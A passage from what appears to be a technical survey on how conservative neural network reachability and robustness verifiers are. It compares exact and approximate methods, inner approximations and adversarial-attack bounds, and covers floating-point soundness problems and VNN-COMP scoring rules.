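| Reach-SDP, initial set split | 5,222.91 | 0.33 |

The second exact method returns a collection of constrained zonotopes, which are zonotopes whose coefficients must also satisfy linear equations. Reach-SDP bounds the network using semidefinite programming, a form of optimisation over matrices. Reach-LP uses faster linear programs instead.

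An error of 3.34 means that the Reach-LP set is 4.34 times as large as the exact one. If size means area, it is about 2.1 times as wide in each dimension. Splitting the initial set into parts reduced the error to 0.23 but took 72 times as long. Computing the exact set as a hybrid zonotope was faster than every approximation except unsplit Reach-LP. Split Reach-SDP took more than 35,000 times as long and still returned a set that was a third too large. For a system this small, most of the approximations offer no advantage.

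Some of the error may come from the initial set, which consists of two separate boxes, with positions from 2.05 to 2.45 and from 2.55 to 2.95. A method that accepts only convex sets has to fill the gap between the boxes or treat them one at a time. The smallest box around both has an area of 0.36, compared with a combined 0.32 for the two boxes, so a method that starts from it has an error of 0.125 before the controller has acted.

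The second example has four state variables and covers one time step. Here Zhang and Xu also tested a relaxed hybrid zonotope, in which the binary coefficients may take any value between −1 and 1. Its error was 0.08, compared with 0.20 for an approximate version of the constrained-zonotope method. The relaxed set took 0.079 seconds to compute, slightly longer than the 0.062 seconds for the exact set.

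Zhang and Xu present a theorem that this relaxation always gives the convex hull of the exact set. The earlier network for m, the smaller of h_1 and h_2, is a counterexample. Its output is always 0, so the convex hull of its reachable set contains only 0. Relaxing the first layer's binary coefficients adds the pair (h_1, h_2) = (0.5, 0.5). The split at the second layer does not remove this pair, so the relaxed set contains m = 0.5. In general, the relaxed set contains the hull but can be larger.

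The error of 0.08 is therefore an upper limit on how much a convex method has to add in this example. The constrained-zonotope approximation is 1.20 times the exact size and the convex hull is at most 1.08 times, so the approximation is at least 1.11 times as large as the hull.

*Forward and Backward Reachability Analysis of Closed-loop Recurrent Neural Networks*, a later study, varies the number of neurons that an algorithm treats exactly in recurrent networks, which keep internal values from one time step to the next. The algorithm keeps the exact ReLU graph for the unstable neurons with the largest triangles, up to a limit the user sets.

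The main example models two carts connected by springs and dampers. One recurrent network imitates the carts and another imitates their controller. By the fifth time step there are nine unstable neurons, so a limit of nine gives the exact set. The study compares this with a limit of two, which reduces the number of binary combinations from at most 512 to at most four. The plots show that the sets computed with a limit of two contain the exact sets at every step, but the study does not report how much larger they are or the running times.

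A second example, with ten hidden neurons, shows the sets shrinking over five increasing limits. A theorem in the same study guarantees this, because a higher limit only replaces triangles with the exact graphs inside them. The plots don't give numbers for how quickly the excess falls as the limit rises, which users need to know. The reference set is exact only for the network that imitates the carts, so it doesn't account for any error in the imitation.

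### The triangle relaxation on four other test problems

Antal, Ábrahám and Masara (2025), in *Generalizing neural network verification to the family of piece-wise linear activation functions*, compared exact and approximate stars in separate software, the C++ library HyPro. They extended both methods to leaky ReLU, which multiplies negative inputs by a small factor instead of setting them to zero, and to other piecewise linear activation functions. These include hard tanh and hard sigmoid, which approximate tanh and sigmoid with straight segments, and the unit step, which jumps from one value to another. The approximate method covers each function's graph with its convex hull, which for ReLU is the triangle.

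The experiments provide little evidence about conservativeness for these additional functions. The ACAS Xu and drone networks use only ReLU, and the thermostat and sonar classifier networks use the new functions only at the output neuron. Antal and colleagues also ran a general exact algorithm for piecewise linear functions on 90 ACAS Xu cases. It produced the same verdicts and the same number of stars as the ReLU version. This comparison tests the software but doesn't measure how loose the approximation is.

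Their detailed table covers 13 networks for the bounded form of ACAS Xu property 4. The exact method proved 12 safe and found that the property fails on the other. The approximate method proved seven of those 12 safe, so it raised five false alarms. On average, exact analysis took 98 seconds on eight threads, and approximate analysis took 11 seconds on one.

The drone problem tests two properties on each of eight networks that keep a drone hovering. Within a limit of 48 hours per case, the exact method proved nine of the 16 properties, found three violated and timed out on four. The approximate method proved none, so it gave false alarms on all nine properties known to be safe. For one of these nine, on a network with hidden layers of 64 and 32 neurons, the approximate method took as long as the exact one, 0.1 seconds.

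The sonar classifier, which distinguishes rocks from metal cylinders, has 60 inputs and one hidden layer of 60 neurons. Antal and colleagues tested four recordings at four values of δ, from 0.00001 to 0.01. The exact method proved 14 of the 16 cases and the approximate method proved 13. The one case that only the exact method proved was a recording at δ = 0.01, where the exact method took 34 seconds and the approximate method took 0.4 seconds.

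The values of δ are a factor of ten apart, so this apparent agreement doesn't show that the certified radius is close to the exact one. For two of the recordings, both methods succeed at 0.001 and fail at 0.01. These results would be the same whether the certified radius were nearly equal to the exact one or little more than a tenth of it.

The thermostat network switches a heater on or off. One of its two properties is violated, and the approximate method correctly failed to prove it. Both methods proved the other property, which requires the heater to switch on at any temperature of 17 degrees or below.

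That property has no lower limit on temperature, so its input set is unbounded. Unbounded sets cause particular problems for the triangle relaxation, whose upper bound is y ≤ λ(v − l). If a neuron's input v has no upper limit, the slope λ becomes 1 and the bound becomes y ≤ v − l, which grows without limit as v increases. If v has no lower limit, only y ≤ u remains. If v has neither limit, the relaxation puts no upper bound on y.

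Antal and colleagues ran a test on ACAS Xu in which they removed the upper limit on the aircraft's own speed from property 4. The exact method then proved the property on seven of the 13 networks. The approximate method proved it on none. Of those seven networks, it gave false alarms on five and timed out on two. On one network, the number of neurons it had to relax rose from 77 to 233 out of 300. Real aircraft have a maximum speed, so the modified property is more a stress test than a realistic requirement.

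The approximate method was also slower than the exact one on 12 of these 13 networks, counting its four timeouts. However, the exact method ran on eight threads and the approximate method on one. If we multiply the exact method's times by eight, it is still faster on six of the networks.

Masara (2023) had already used HyPro on the same four problems in the thesis *Star Set Based Reachability Analysis of Neural Networks*, so the thesis and the 2025 article are not fully independent and should not count as two confirmations.

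### Why the same relaxation gives such different results

The approximate star method, with the triangle for ReLU, appears in both the 2019 and the 2025 tests. The share of safe properties it proves ranges from none to all:

| Test problem | Known to be safe | Proved by approximate stars |
|---|---|---|
| ACAS Xu, 17 cases (2019) | 17 | 16 |
| ACAS Xu, property 4, 13 networks (2025) | 12 | 7 |
| ACAS Xu, property 4 without a speed limit (2025) | 7 | 0 |
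| Drone hovering (2025) | 9 | 0 |
| Sonar classifier (2025) | 14 | 13 |
| Thermostat (2025) | 1 | 1 |

The first two rows are not a reliable comparison of NNV and HyPro. On two of the four networks that appear in both tests, NNV's approximate star proved what its study calls property 3, while HyPro's failed to prove what its study calls property 4. The two studies number the properties differently, and it isn't clear whether these are the same property. The input sets also seem to differ, because the exact set for one of the shared networks has 421 stars in the 2019 study and 1,805 in the 2025 study.

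Network size does not explain the results. The approximate method failed on both properties of the smallest drone network, which has 48 hidden neurons, compared with 300 in each ACAS Xu network.

The number of relaxed neurons explains somewhat more. It can be calculated from the detailed table for the 12 networks on which the bounded property 4 holds, because each relaxed neuron adds one coefficient to the star. The approximate method relaxed an average of 74 neurons on the networks where it raised a false alarm and 56 on those where it proved the property. The two groups overlap, though. The method raised a false alarm on a network with 49 relaxed neurons and proved the property on one with 77.

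The number of stars in the exact set is also a poor guide to how loose the approximation is. The approximate method proved the property on a network whose exact set has 8,708 stars but failed on one whose exact set has 542. The approximation is therefore not necessarily loose on problems that take a long time to analyze exactly.

The distance between the exact set and the unsafe region may explain much of the rest, but neither study reports it. On the drone networks, the bound from the approximate set could be too loose for each proof by 1% of the output range or by several times that range. The data to distinguish these cases existed, because the exact method had computed the full reachable set for all nine safe properties. One linear program per star would have given the exact bound, and one more on the approximate star would have given the gap.

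## What stands in for the exact set when it cannot be computed

The comparisons in the previous section used networks small enough for exact analysis. For larger networks, and for most systems with a neural controller, researchers have to compare an over-approximation with a substitute for the exact set. Four substitutes are common, and each can differ from the exact set, but usually in a known direction.

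| Substitute | Difference from the exact set | Effect on the measured excess |
|---|---|---|
| Sampled outputs | misses extreme outputs | usually too large |
| Guaranteed inner approximation | may leave out real outputs | never too small |
| Adversarial attack | may overlook the smallest harmful change | never too small |
| Another over-approximation | may contain impossible outputs | never too large |

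### Sampled outputs

A program can run the network on random inputs and draw the smallest box B around the outputs. Everett, Habibi and How (2021), in *Efficient Reachability Analysis of Closed-Loop Systems with Neural Network Controllers*, use such a box to score a computed set S:

error = area(S)/area(B) − 1.

An error of 0 means the two areas are equal, and an error of 1 means S has twice the area of the box.

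They applied the score over five time steps to a double integrator, a type of position-and-velocity system that Zhang and Xu also analysed. The controller was a ReLU network with two hidden layers of five neurons. Their method, Reach-LP, bounds the controller's output between two linear functions of the state and finds the extreme next states by linear programming. They compared it with Reach-SDP, then ran both methods again with the initial set split into 16 parts. Later that year, Everett, Habibi and colleagues (2021) repeated the test in a journal article, *Reachability Analysis of Neural Feedback Loops*.

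| Method | Error, conference paper | Seconds | Error, journal article | Seconds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reach-SDP | 206 | 20.31 | 207 | 42.57 |
| Reach-SDP, split | 19.35 | 347.14 | 12 | 670.26 |
| Reach-LP | 848 | 0.63 | 1,590 | 0.017 |
| Reach-LP, split | 19.87 | 9.87 | 34 | 0.263 |

The conference paper reports a tenfold gain in tightness, the ratio of 206 to 19.87. Because the score uses area, the sets differ by a factor of only about 3 in each dimension. The gain comes from splitting the initial set, since the paper compares split Reach-LP with unsplit Reach-SDP. When both methods split the set, their errors are nearly equal, but Reach-LP takes 10 seconds and Reach-SDP takes almost six minutes.

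Reach-SDP proved the tested property despite its error of 206. The property required the system to avoid one region and finish with both state variables between −0.25 and 0.25, and only unsplit Reach-LP failed to prove it. The controller steers the system towards the origin, so the box around the samples probably becomes very small, and dividing by its area turns a modest excess into a large error.

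The controller has only ten ReLU neurons, so computing the exact set might have been feasible, as it was for Zhang and Xu's double integrator a year later.

### Why the reported gain fell from tenfold to fivefold

In the journal article's version of the same comparison, Reach-SDP's error is 6.1 times that of split Reach-LP, which the article describes as a fivefold gain. The ratio was previously 10.4. It fell because split Reach-LP's error rose from 19.87 to 34, while Reach-SDP's hardly changed.

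The article does not explain why Reach-LP's error rose. A smaller box around the samples would not account for it, because that would have raised the errors of all four methods, and Reach-SDP's stayed almost the same. The article's switch from linear programs to a direct formula explains much of the gain in speed but not the larger error, because the formula returns the same sets.

A more plausible cause is how the two papers handle limits on the control input. The conference paper cuts off the linear bounds at those limits, while the journal article adds ReLU layers that clip the controller's output. Everett and colleagues note that relaxing these extra neurons can make the result more conservative. The cause remains unknown, because they do not say whether the double-integrator test used the extra layers, and the layers would not explain why split Reach-SDP became tighter, with its error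 falling from 19.35 to 12.

### How sampling overstates the excess

Random samples rarely include the most extreme outputs, especially when those outputs require many inputs to take extreme values together. Suppose a network computes y = x_1 + … + x_100, with each input drawn uniformly and independently from [−1, 1]. Interval analysis finds the exact range, [−100, 100]. But the sum has a standard deviation of only about 5.8, so 10,000 samples typically reach about ±22. An evaluation that used the sampled range as the reference would make the exact bound appear about 4.5 times too wide.

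More samples help little. A million samples would reach about ±28, and the chance that a single sample exceeds 50 is less than one in 10^17.

The bias is small when there are few inputs. For y = x_1 + x_2, the largest and smallest of 10,000 sampled outputs are typically within about 1% of the true limits of ±2. The double integrator's initial set also has only two dimensions, so missed extremes are unlikely to explain errors in the hundreds.

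Noise can give a small system many inputs. Everett and colleagues also analysed a quadrotor with six state variables over 12 time steps, adding random noise to its motion and sensors. Each simulated flight depends on 150 random numbers, six for the initial state and 12 for each step. The boxes they computed cover the worst combination of these numbers, which random flights are very unlikely to produce. The gap between the boxes and the sampled flights therefore overstates how far the boxes extend beyond the exact reachable set.

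The bias does not change the ranking of methods, because the score divides every area by the area of the same box. But it can change how much better one method appears than another. Suppose the exact set is a box of area 1 and two methods return boxes of area 1.1 and 1.2. Their true errors are 0.1 and 0.2, a twofold difference. If the box around the samples has an area of 0.8, the measured errors are 0.375 and 0.5, which differ by a factor of 1.3. This distortion is negligible for errors in the hundreds.

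The score can also err in the opposite direction, because a box around real outputs may contain outputs the network cannot produce. In the two-neuron example, samples of (h_1, h_2) all lie on the two segments, but the smallest box around them covers almost the whole unit square. The triangle relaxation has an area of 0.5, so its error is about −0.5 even though it contains every real output. The score therefore works best for methods that return boxes.

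Samples can also guide a verifier without affecting its guarantee. The journal article describes a procedure that repeatedly splits the part of the initial set whose computed outputs extend furthest beyond the samples. It stops splitting a part once its computed outputs lie inside the box around the samples, because that part can no longer enlarge the overall box. Poor samples can waste computing time, but the result still contains every reachable state.

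### Guaranteed inner approximations

The exact set contains the inner approximation and lies inside the over-approximation. In any direction, the over-approximation is therefore wider than the exact set by at most the difference between the two approximations' widths.

Goubault and Putot, in *RINO*, compute both sets for systems whose neural controllers use smooth activation functions such as sigmoid and tanh. The method uses the rate at which an output f changes with each input. Suppose the inputs fill a box with centre c and half-widths r_i. Let m_i and M_i be the smallest and largest absolute values of the derivative of f with respect to input i over the box. The exact range then contains the interval

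f(c) ± (m_1r_1 + … + m_nr_n)

and lies within the interval

f(c) ± (M_1r_1 + … + M_nr_n).

The inner interval is valid because a derivative that never reaches zero keeps the same sign. Moving input i from the centre to one end of its range therefore raises the output by at least m_ir_i, and moving it to the other end lowers the output by at least m_ir_i. Because the output is continuous, it takes every value in between.

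For tanh(x) on [−0.5, 0.5], the derivative lies between about 0.786 and 1, so the inner range is [−0.393, 0.393] and the outer range is [−0.5, 0.5]. The exact range is [−0.462, 0.462]. For x² on [−1, 1], the derivative passes through zero, so the inner range is the single value 0, although the exact range is [0, 1]. In practice, the tool only has bounds on f(c) and the derivatives, and the inner range is empty if the bounds on f(c) are too wide.

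The main results cover 14 test systems with 40 state variables in total. RINO found a non-empty inner range for only 15 of the 40 state variables. For 12 of those 15, the inner range was between 25% and 74% as wide as the outer one. For the other three, the two ranges coincided to the precision shown.

These three variables come from an adaptive cruise control test, in which one car follows another. They describe the car in front, but in the test's equations the network affects only the car behind, so the agreement is no evidence that the tool analyses the network tightly. For the car behind, the inner range of the position was 74% as wide as the outer range, and the other two variables had no inner range.

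A wide gap between the inner and outer approximations can also come from a poor inner approximation. In a test called B1 with a sigmoid controller, the inner range of the first state variable is about 0.013 wide and the outer range about 0.052. By these widths alone, the outer range could be up to four times as wide as the exact range. But Goubault and Putot plotted sampled trajectories that cover almost the same range as the outer approximation, so most of the gap comes from the inner approximation.

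For a single output, samples can also give a guaranteed inner approximation. A continuous network over a connected input set takes every value between any two of its outputs, so the interval from the lowest to the highest sampled output lies within the exact range, apart from rounding error. In B1, this interval is much wider than RINO's inner range. However, RINO's guarantee, unlike ordinary simulation, covers the error in solving the system's differential equations.

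The guarantee from samples does not hold for several outputs at once, because points between the samples may be unreachable. Inner approximations can also handle several outputs, but this is harder. In B1, the pairs of state variables eventually lie almost on a curve, so any two-dimensional inner set must be thin.

For ReLU networks, Kopetzki and Günnemann (2020), in *Reachable Sets of Classifiers and Regression Models*, propose an inner approximation called RsU. It starts with a zonotope and processes each layer as follows:

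1. It applies the weights and biases, which map a zonotope exactly to another zonotope.
2. It finds the coordinates that can be both positive and negative, and considers each combination of signs separately.
3. For each combination, it fits a smaller zonotope inside the corresponding part by shortening the original generators and moving the centre.
4. It sets the negative coordinates to zero and passes the resulting collection of zonotopes to the next layer.

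In the |x| network, the inputs to the hidden neurons form a segment from (−1, 1) to (1, −1). Cutting it at the origin gives two shorter segments, which are also zonotopes, so the method can recover the exact set. With more dimensions, the parts are often not zonotopes. For example, cutting the diamond |a| + |b| ≤ 2 along the line b = 0 leaves two triangles. A zonotope that lies inside one of these triangles and has sides parallel to the diamond's can cover at most half of that triangle.

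The number of sign combinations can double with each unstable neuron, so Kopetzki and Günnemann also describe a version that limits the number of zonotopes. RsU can discard small parts to stay below the limit, because a smaller inner approximation is still valid. Their over-approximation method, RsO, has to cover every part, so it can only merge them. The limit saves time in both methods but widens the gap between the inner and outer sets.

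### Adversarial attacks as the other limit

An adversarial attack searches for a small input change that makes a classifier choose the wrong label. PGD, a standard attack, repeatedly moves the input in a direction that makes an error more likely and returns it to the permitted region whenever it leaves. This directed search can find extremes that random samples miss. For the sum of 100 inputs, every derivative is 1, so following the derivatives leads directly to the output of 100.

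If an attack succeeds with a change of size δ_A and a verifier certifies the radius δ_V, the exact radius δ* lies between them:

δ_V ≤ δ* ≤ δ_A.

The ratio δ_V/δ_A is therefore at most δ_V/δ*, the share of the exact radius that the verifier certifies. A weak attack makes the verifier look more conservative than it is, so a stronger attack can raise the ratio even if the verifier stays the same.

The same reasoning applies to verdicts. Suppose a verifier proves 60 of 100 images robust and an attack changes the label of 25 others. The remaining 15 are undecided, so between 60 and 75 images are robust, and the verifier has proved between 80% and 100% of the robust ones. Only the 15 undecided images would need an exact method.

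Salman and colleagues used attacks in this way in their study of convex relaxations, which took more than 22 CPU-years. Much of the computation for the best layer-by-layer relaxation goes into its intermediate bounds. Every neuron needs a lower and an upper bound, and finding each one is a separate optimisation problem that depends on the bounds in earlier layers. Practical verifiers usually use faster approximations instead.

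The study compared the best relaxation with Wong and Kolter's fast verifier on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks of different sizes, trained in different ways. The relaxation certified only slightly larger radii. The smallest harmful change that PGD found was consistently 1.5 to 5 times as large as the radius the relaxation certified. The exact radius can be no larger than that change, so the relaxation certified at least 20% of the exact radius in the worst case and at least 67% in the best.

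The gap between a verifier and an attack could arise because the verifier falls short of the best result for its class, because that best result falls short of the exact radius, or because the attack fails to find the smallest harmful change. In the experiment, the first shortfall was small, so better software for the same kind of relaxation would have closed little of the gap.

The radii alone do not show how much of the remaining gap is due to the attack. Salman and colleagues also compared robust error, the share of test images for which some permitted change produces a wrong label. An attack gives a lower bound on this share, and a verifier gives an upper bound. For some networks, they also had the exact share from MILP. The best relaxation did not significantly close the gap to the exact share either, so a weak attack cannot account for the whole gap.

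This check probably favours networks that are easier to verify. Salman and colleagues note that exact MILP verification is fast for networks trained with Wong and Kolter's method and much slower for normally trained ones. For normally trained networks, an attack is therefore more likely to provide the only available bound.

They also proved that solving a dual problem, as many fast verifiers do, does not avoid the limit. Every candidate solution to the dual gives a valid lower bound on the margin, but the best solution for the relaxed network gives the same bound as the best relaxation. The best bound is also the same for a dual of the original problem, which keeps the real activation functions instead of relaxing them. The result covers ReLU, sigmoid, tanh and several other activation functions.

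### How verifiers get past the barrier

The barrier applies to relaxations that replace each activation function separately and don't use case splits. Verifiers can therefore get past it by relaxing several quantities together or by splitting the problem into cases.

The barrier does not apply to the joint relaxation by Tjandraatmadja and colleagues or to multi-neuron relaxations such as k-ReLU. It also does not apply to a semidefinite relaxation that Salman and colleagues mention, which describes the ReLU with quadratic constraints. They did not see how to extend this relaxation to other activation functions such as max-pooling.

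Splitting is how branch-and-bound verifiers such as α,β-CROWN avoid the limit. The earlier network for the larger of two numbers, x_2 + max(0, x_1 − x_2), shows why it works. For inputs between 0 and 1, the triangle relaxation gives an upper bound of 1.5 instead of 1, but a single split removes the excess:

- If x_1 ≥ x_2, the neuron is active and the output is x_1, which is at most 1.
- If x_1 ≤ x_2, the neuron is inactive and the output is x_2, which is also at most 1.

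After the split, the neuron is stable in both cases and needs no relaxation. The verifier can still use a fast, loose relaxation for the other neurons in each case, because further splits correct its errors. The barrier then affects the number of cases and the running time, but not which properties the verifier can eventually prove. On large networks, the verifier may run out of time first, so an attack is still useful as a limit from the other side.

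### Comparing one over-approximation with another

Many evaluations only compare over-approximations with each other, which ranks them but leaves their distance from the exact set unknown. Suppose one method returns an interval of width 1 and another reduces it to 0.7, a reported improvement of 30%. The second method has removed all of the excess if the exact width is 0.7, but only a third of it if the exact width is 0.1.

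Using the tightest known over-approximation as the reference makes every method look less conservative than it is, and the tightest one appears to have no excess. Inner approximations and attacks err in the opposite direction, so the two kinds of reference complement each other.

Goubault and Putot compared RINO with Verisig 2.0 and ReachNN*, two other tools for systems with neural controllers, and reported enough data to calculate the ratio limits in the table. The table covers the first state variable in B1 with the sigmoid controller. RINO's outer range gives the lower limit on each ratio, and its inner range gives the upper limit.

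| Tool | Width of the outer range | Width divided by the exact width |
|---|---|---|
| RINO | 0.052 | 1 to 4.0 |
| Verisig 2.0 | 0.058 | 1.1 to 4.4 |
| ReachNN* | 0.118 | 2.3 to 9.0 |

If RINO's results are correct, ReachNN*'s range is at least 2.3 times as wide as the exact range. Comparing the outer ranges is enough to establish this lower limit, but the upper limits require the inner range. The sampled trajectories nearly fill RINO's outer range, so the true ratios are probably close to the lower limits.

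Across all tests, Verisig 2.0's ranges were between 60% and 288% as wide as RINO's, and which tool was tighter sometimes changed within the same system. In B1 with a tanh controller, Verisig 2.0 was tighter for the first variable and RINO for the second. Both ranges are supposed to contain the exact one, so a user can combine the narrower range for each variable into a smaller box than either tool returns.

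Settings such as the time step can also change which tool computes the narrower ranges. RINO had the narrower range for three of the four variables in the two versions of B1 with a time step of 0.05 seconds, but Verisig 2.0 had the narrower range for all four with a step of 0.01. The smaller step made RINO's ranges in B1 between 1.8 and 4.3 times as wide, although Goubault and Putot describe its precision as relatively stable across time steps. They explain that smaller steps reduce the error in the time calculation but require the tool to approximate the set more often.

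Comparing widths also assumes that both tools have enclosed the same exact set. In the TORA test with a tanh controller, RINO's range for the fourth state variable is about [0.307, 0.332] and Verisig 2.0's is about [0.492, 0.524]. Two valid over-approximations of the same set must overlap, and these do not. The tools may have analysed different models or moments in time, or one of the results may be wrong. The comparison still lists Verisig 2.0's range as 128% as wide as RINO's, and readers cannot tell from that ratio that the ranges are disjoint.

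## Numerical error, software bugs and rules for deciding who is right

An exact algorithm can still return the wrong set. Its proof of correctness assumes exact arithmetic, but most programs use floating-point numbers, which are rounded to a fixed number of digits. The program may also contain bugs. Every measure of conservativeness uses the returned set as its reference, so an error in that set can make a verifier look looser or tighter than it is.

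### How rounding changes an exact result

*No Soundness in the Real World* (Szász, Bánhelyi and Jelasity, 2025) gives two examples of rounding error. In single precision, 2^24 + 1 − 2^24 equals 0, because 2^24 + 1 has one binary digit too many and rounds to 2^24. In double precision, the answer is 1. The order of operations also matters. In double precision, 2^53 + 1 − 2^53 gives 0, while 2^53 − 2^53 + 1 gives 1.

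The exact star method uses linear programs to find which neurons are unstable and which pieces are empty. *Analyzing Deep Neural Networks with Symbolic Propagation* (2019) warns that a floating-point solver may wrongly report that such a problem has a solution or that it has none. Small errors often do little harm. If a neuron's largest input is 10^−9 and the solver reports −10^−9, the algorithm treats the neuron as inactive, and its output is wrong by at most 10^−9.

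Missing a whole piece of the exact set causes a larger error. If the solver wrongly reported that the vertical segment of hidden-value pairs in the |x| network was empty, the supposedly exact set would contain only the horizontal segment. The triangle's Hausdorff distance to that set would rise from 0.5 to 1, although the triangle had not changed.

MILP solvers can err in the other direction because they treat a value as a whole number if it is within a small tolerance. Suppose a solver accepts z = 0.00001 as 0 in the earlier encoding of a ReLU neuron, where s ≤ M⁻z and y = v + s. With M⁻ = 1,000, s can be as large as 0.01, so an active neuron can output 0.01 more than its input. The computed "exact" bound may then be too high, and a verifier with a correct, tight bound would appear tighter than the exact answer. A smaller M⁻ reduces the error, which is at most 0.00001 when M⁻ = 1.

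### The verified network and the network that runs

An exact answer about a real-valued network may still be wrong about the program that implements it. Jia and Rinard (2020), in *Exploiting Verified Neural Networks via Floating Point Numerical Error*, tested this with MIPVerify, a complete verifier, on MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks. They looked for images very close to the limit of robustness and tried five implementations of the networks' convolutional layers, two for CPUs and three for GPUs. For each implementation, they found images that had been verified as robust but that the network misclassified after a permitted change. The implementations round differently, so a misclassification in one need not occur in another.

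Szász and colleagues distinguish between theoretical soundness, which concerns the real-valued network, and practical soundness, which concerns the network as deployed. Running the verifier in exact arithmetic achieves only theoretical soundness, unless the deployed network also uses exact arithmetic. They built networks that behave differently depending on the hardware and software that run them, and every verifier they tested failed to bound the deployed outputs correctly. On parallel hardware, the order of additions can vary from run to run, so one input may have several possible outputs. They knew of no verifier that is sound when the order of operations varies at random.

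These are deliberate attacks, and ordinary networks are less exposed. Murray (2026), in *Lipschitz-Based Robustness Certification Under Floating-Point Execution*, tested a certifier that is formally proved correct and computes in exact rational arithmetic. It certifies an image if the margin between the top score and each other score exceeds L·ε, where ε is the permitted change and L limits how fast the margin can vary. Murray found false certificates for three ordinary single-precision networks, but only for ε between about 4 × 10^−8 and 2 × 10^−6. At the usual values, between 0.141 and 0.3, a search among ordinary digital images found no false certificates.

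The certifier's conservativeness helps explain this result. Rounding can produce a false certificate only if its effect exceeds both the spare margin in the test and the amount by which L·ε overestimates the real change. A complete verifier doesn't overestimate the change, so its verdicts near the boundary are more vulnerable to rounding.

The buffer can fail when rounding errors are large. Murray altered the weights of the MNIST network so that its rounding errors grew about a million times larger, while its accuracy fell only from 98.40% to 98.33%. In real arithmetic the network was almost unchanged, and the certifier still approved 9,549 of 10,000 test images at ε = 0.3. The search found counterexamples to 24 of those certificates. On similarly altered Fashion MNIST and CIFAR-10 networks, it found counterexamples to 204 and 370 certificates. These are minimum counts because the search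 can miss counterexamples.

Allowing for rounding makes a verifier sound for a specified floating-point format, but also makes it more conservative. Murray's certifier requires a larger margin to cover the greatest possible difference between the real-valued and floating-point outputs. This reduced verified accuracy only slightly, except on the CIFAR-10 network. Murray compared it with GPUPoly, the version of ERAN for graphics processors, which also allows for rounding. In single precision, GPUPoly certified almost nothing on four of five image networks. Someone comparing its results with exact sets could mistake this loss for a loose relaxation of the neurons, although most of it comes from the allowance for rounding.

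### The 2023 vision-transformer benchmark

In the 2023 competition, a numerical solver's wrong answers made one verifier appear almost perfect. The developers of α,β-CROWN had contributed a benchmark with two small vision transformers, which are image classifiers that divide a picture into patches and combine information from all of them. Verifiers had to decide whether 200 CIFAR-10 classifications stayed the same when each colour value changed by at most 1/255. Brix, Bak and colleagues (2023) explain in *The Fourth International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2023)* that the developers had removed every image for which an attack succeeded or a simple verifier could easily prove robustness, which left the cases whose true answers were hardest to establish.

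The verifier Marabou reported that all 200 properties were safe, and no other participant found a counterexample. The α,β-CROWN team later discovered that the result was unsound. Marabou first computed bounds in the style of DeepPoly and then passed the remaining problem to Gurobi, a commercial optimisation solver. Gurobi could return "infeasible", meaning that no counterexample exists, on problems where counterexamples were expected. Marabou's developers were still working on the issue when Brix and colleagues published their report.

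The discovery invalidates the proofs, but some or even most of the 200 properties may still hold. Without ground truth, nobody could tell how many do, and Marabou does not appear in the competition's table of incorrect results. Someone who measured conservativeness by the share of properties proved would have concluded that Marabou raised no false alarms.

*SoundnessBench* (Zhou, Shen and colleagues, 2024) uses this case to argue for test problems with known answers. Comparing verifiers with each other cannot expose a false proof if no other verifier can find the counterexample.

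Bugs can also occur before the analysis starts. In the same competition, the verifier NeuralSAT received 35 penalties, all because it misread the constraints of one benchmark. Even a flawless exact algorithm gives a wrong answer if it receives the wrong property. Until 2026, the competition's property format had no precisely defined syntax, and each team wrote its own parser. The new version has a formal grammar and comes with shared parsers for several programming languages.

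### How the competition scores verdicts

Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) describe the current rules in *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. A tool earns 10 points for a correct verdict, whether the property is safe or violated, loses 150 for an incorrect one, and earns nothing for a timeout, crash or "unknown". If two tools disagree, the one that claims a violation must supply a valid counterexample. The organisers run the network on the submitted input themselves and ignore any output that the tool reports.

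A "safe" verdict, by contrast, needs no evidence and counts as correct unless another tool refutes it. If r is the chance that another tool refutes a guess of "safe", the expected score is 10(1 − r) − 150r, so the penalty discourages guessing only when r is above 1/16, or 6.25%. On a benchmark that already excludes every property an attack can refute, r may well be lower than that.

SobolBox searches for extreme outputs by sampling and optimisation, and reports "safe" if the range of outputs it has found avoids the unsafe region. That range is an inner approximation, so the verdict can be wrong, and the tool's own description calls these verdicts unsound. On ACAS Xu in 2026, SobolBox earned points for 115 "safe" verdicts and received no penalties. All 115 were probably correct, because three other tools decided all 186 instances, finding 139 safe and 47 violated.

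On a benchmark of image-generating networks, SobolBox received two penalties but earned points for nine "safe" verdicts. α,β-CROWN, which won the competition, proved only eight properties in that benchmark, so it left at least one of SobolBox's nine unproved. Points for such a verdict show only that no tool found a counterexample.

The number of penalties is also a poor measure of unsoundness, because the competition's table of incorrect results includes missing counterexamples, which don't show whether a tool's proofs are sound. The verifier Agate had the most penalties in 2026, with 955, and its developer reports that a last-minute bug made its counterexamples invalid.

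### The 2026 rule for counterexamples

A counterexample can fail a check because of rounding alone. Earlier competitions therefore allowed counterexamples to violate the constraints by a small tolerance. But a property that holds under the original constraints can be violated under the looser ones.

Two opposite verdicts on the |x| network could both count as correct. Suppose the input set is [−1, 1], the unsafe region is y ≥ 1.00005 and the tolerance is 0.0001. The exact reachable set is [0, 1], so the property is safe, and one tool proves it. Another tool submits x = 1 as a counterexample. Its output is 1, which is 0.00005 below the unsafe region but inside the loosened region, y ≥ 0.99995. Both tools are therefore right, because theוproof applies to the original property and the counterexample to the loosened one. If the organisers had also accepted x = 1 as a refutation, the first tool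 would have lost 150 points for a valid proof.

Since 2026, the submitted input must satisfy the input constraints exactly. The organisers then compute the network's output for that input with a fixed version of ONNX Runtime. If the output satisfies the unsafe region's constraints exactly, the counterexample is correct and refutes any "safe" verdict. If the output satisfies them only to within a tolerance of 0.0001, the tool still earns full points, but the counterexample cannot refute another tool's "safe" verdict. The table applies these rules to the |x| network.

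| Unsafe region | Submitted input | Output | Result under the 2026 rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| y ≥ 0.8 | 0.9 | 0.9 | correct, and refutes a "safe" verdict |
| y ≥ 1.00005 | 1 | 1 | earns points, but refutes nothing |
| y ≥ 1.00005 | 1.00005 | 1.00005 | incorrect, because the input is outside [−1, 1] |
| y ≥ 1.5 | 1 | 1 | incorrect, because the output is too low |

In the second row, two tools with opposite verdicts can both earn 10 points. The new rule protects the tool with the valid proof from a penalty but does not determine which verdict is true. Anyone who uses the competition's results as ground truth should therefore leave out violations that hold only within the tolerance.

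The effect of the tolerance also depends on the scale of the outputs. Multiplying the |x| network's output and the threshold by 10 does not change whether the property holds. But the output for x = 1 would then miss the unsafe region by 0.0005, and the same counterexample would count as incorrect.

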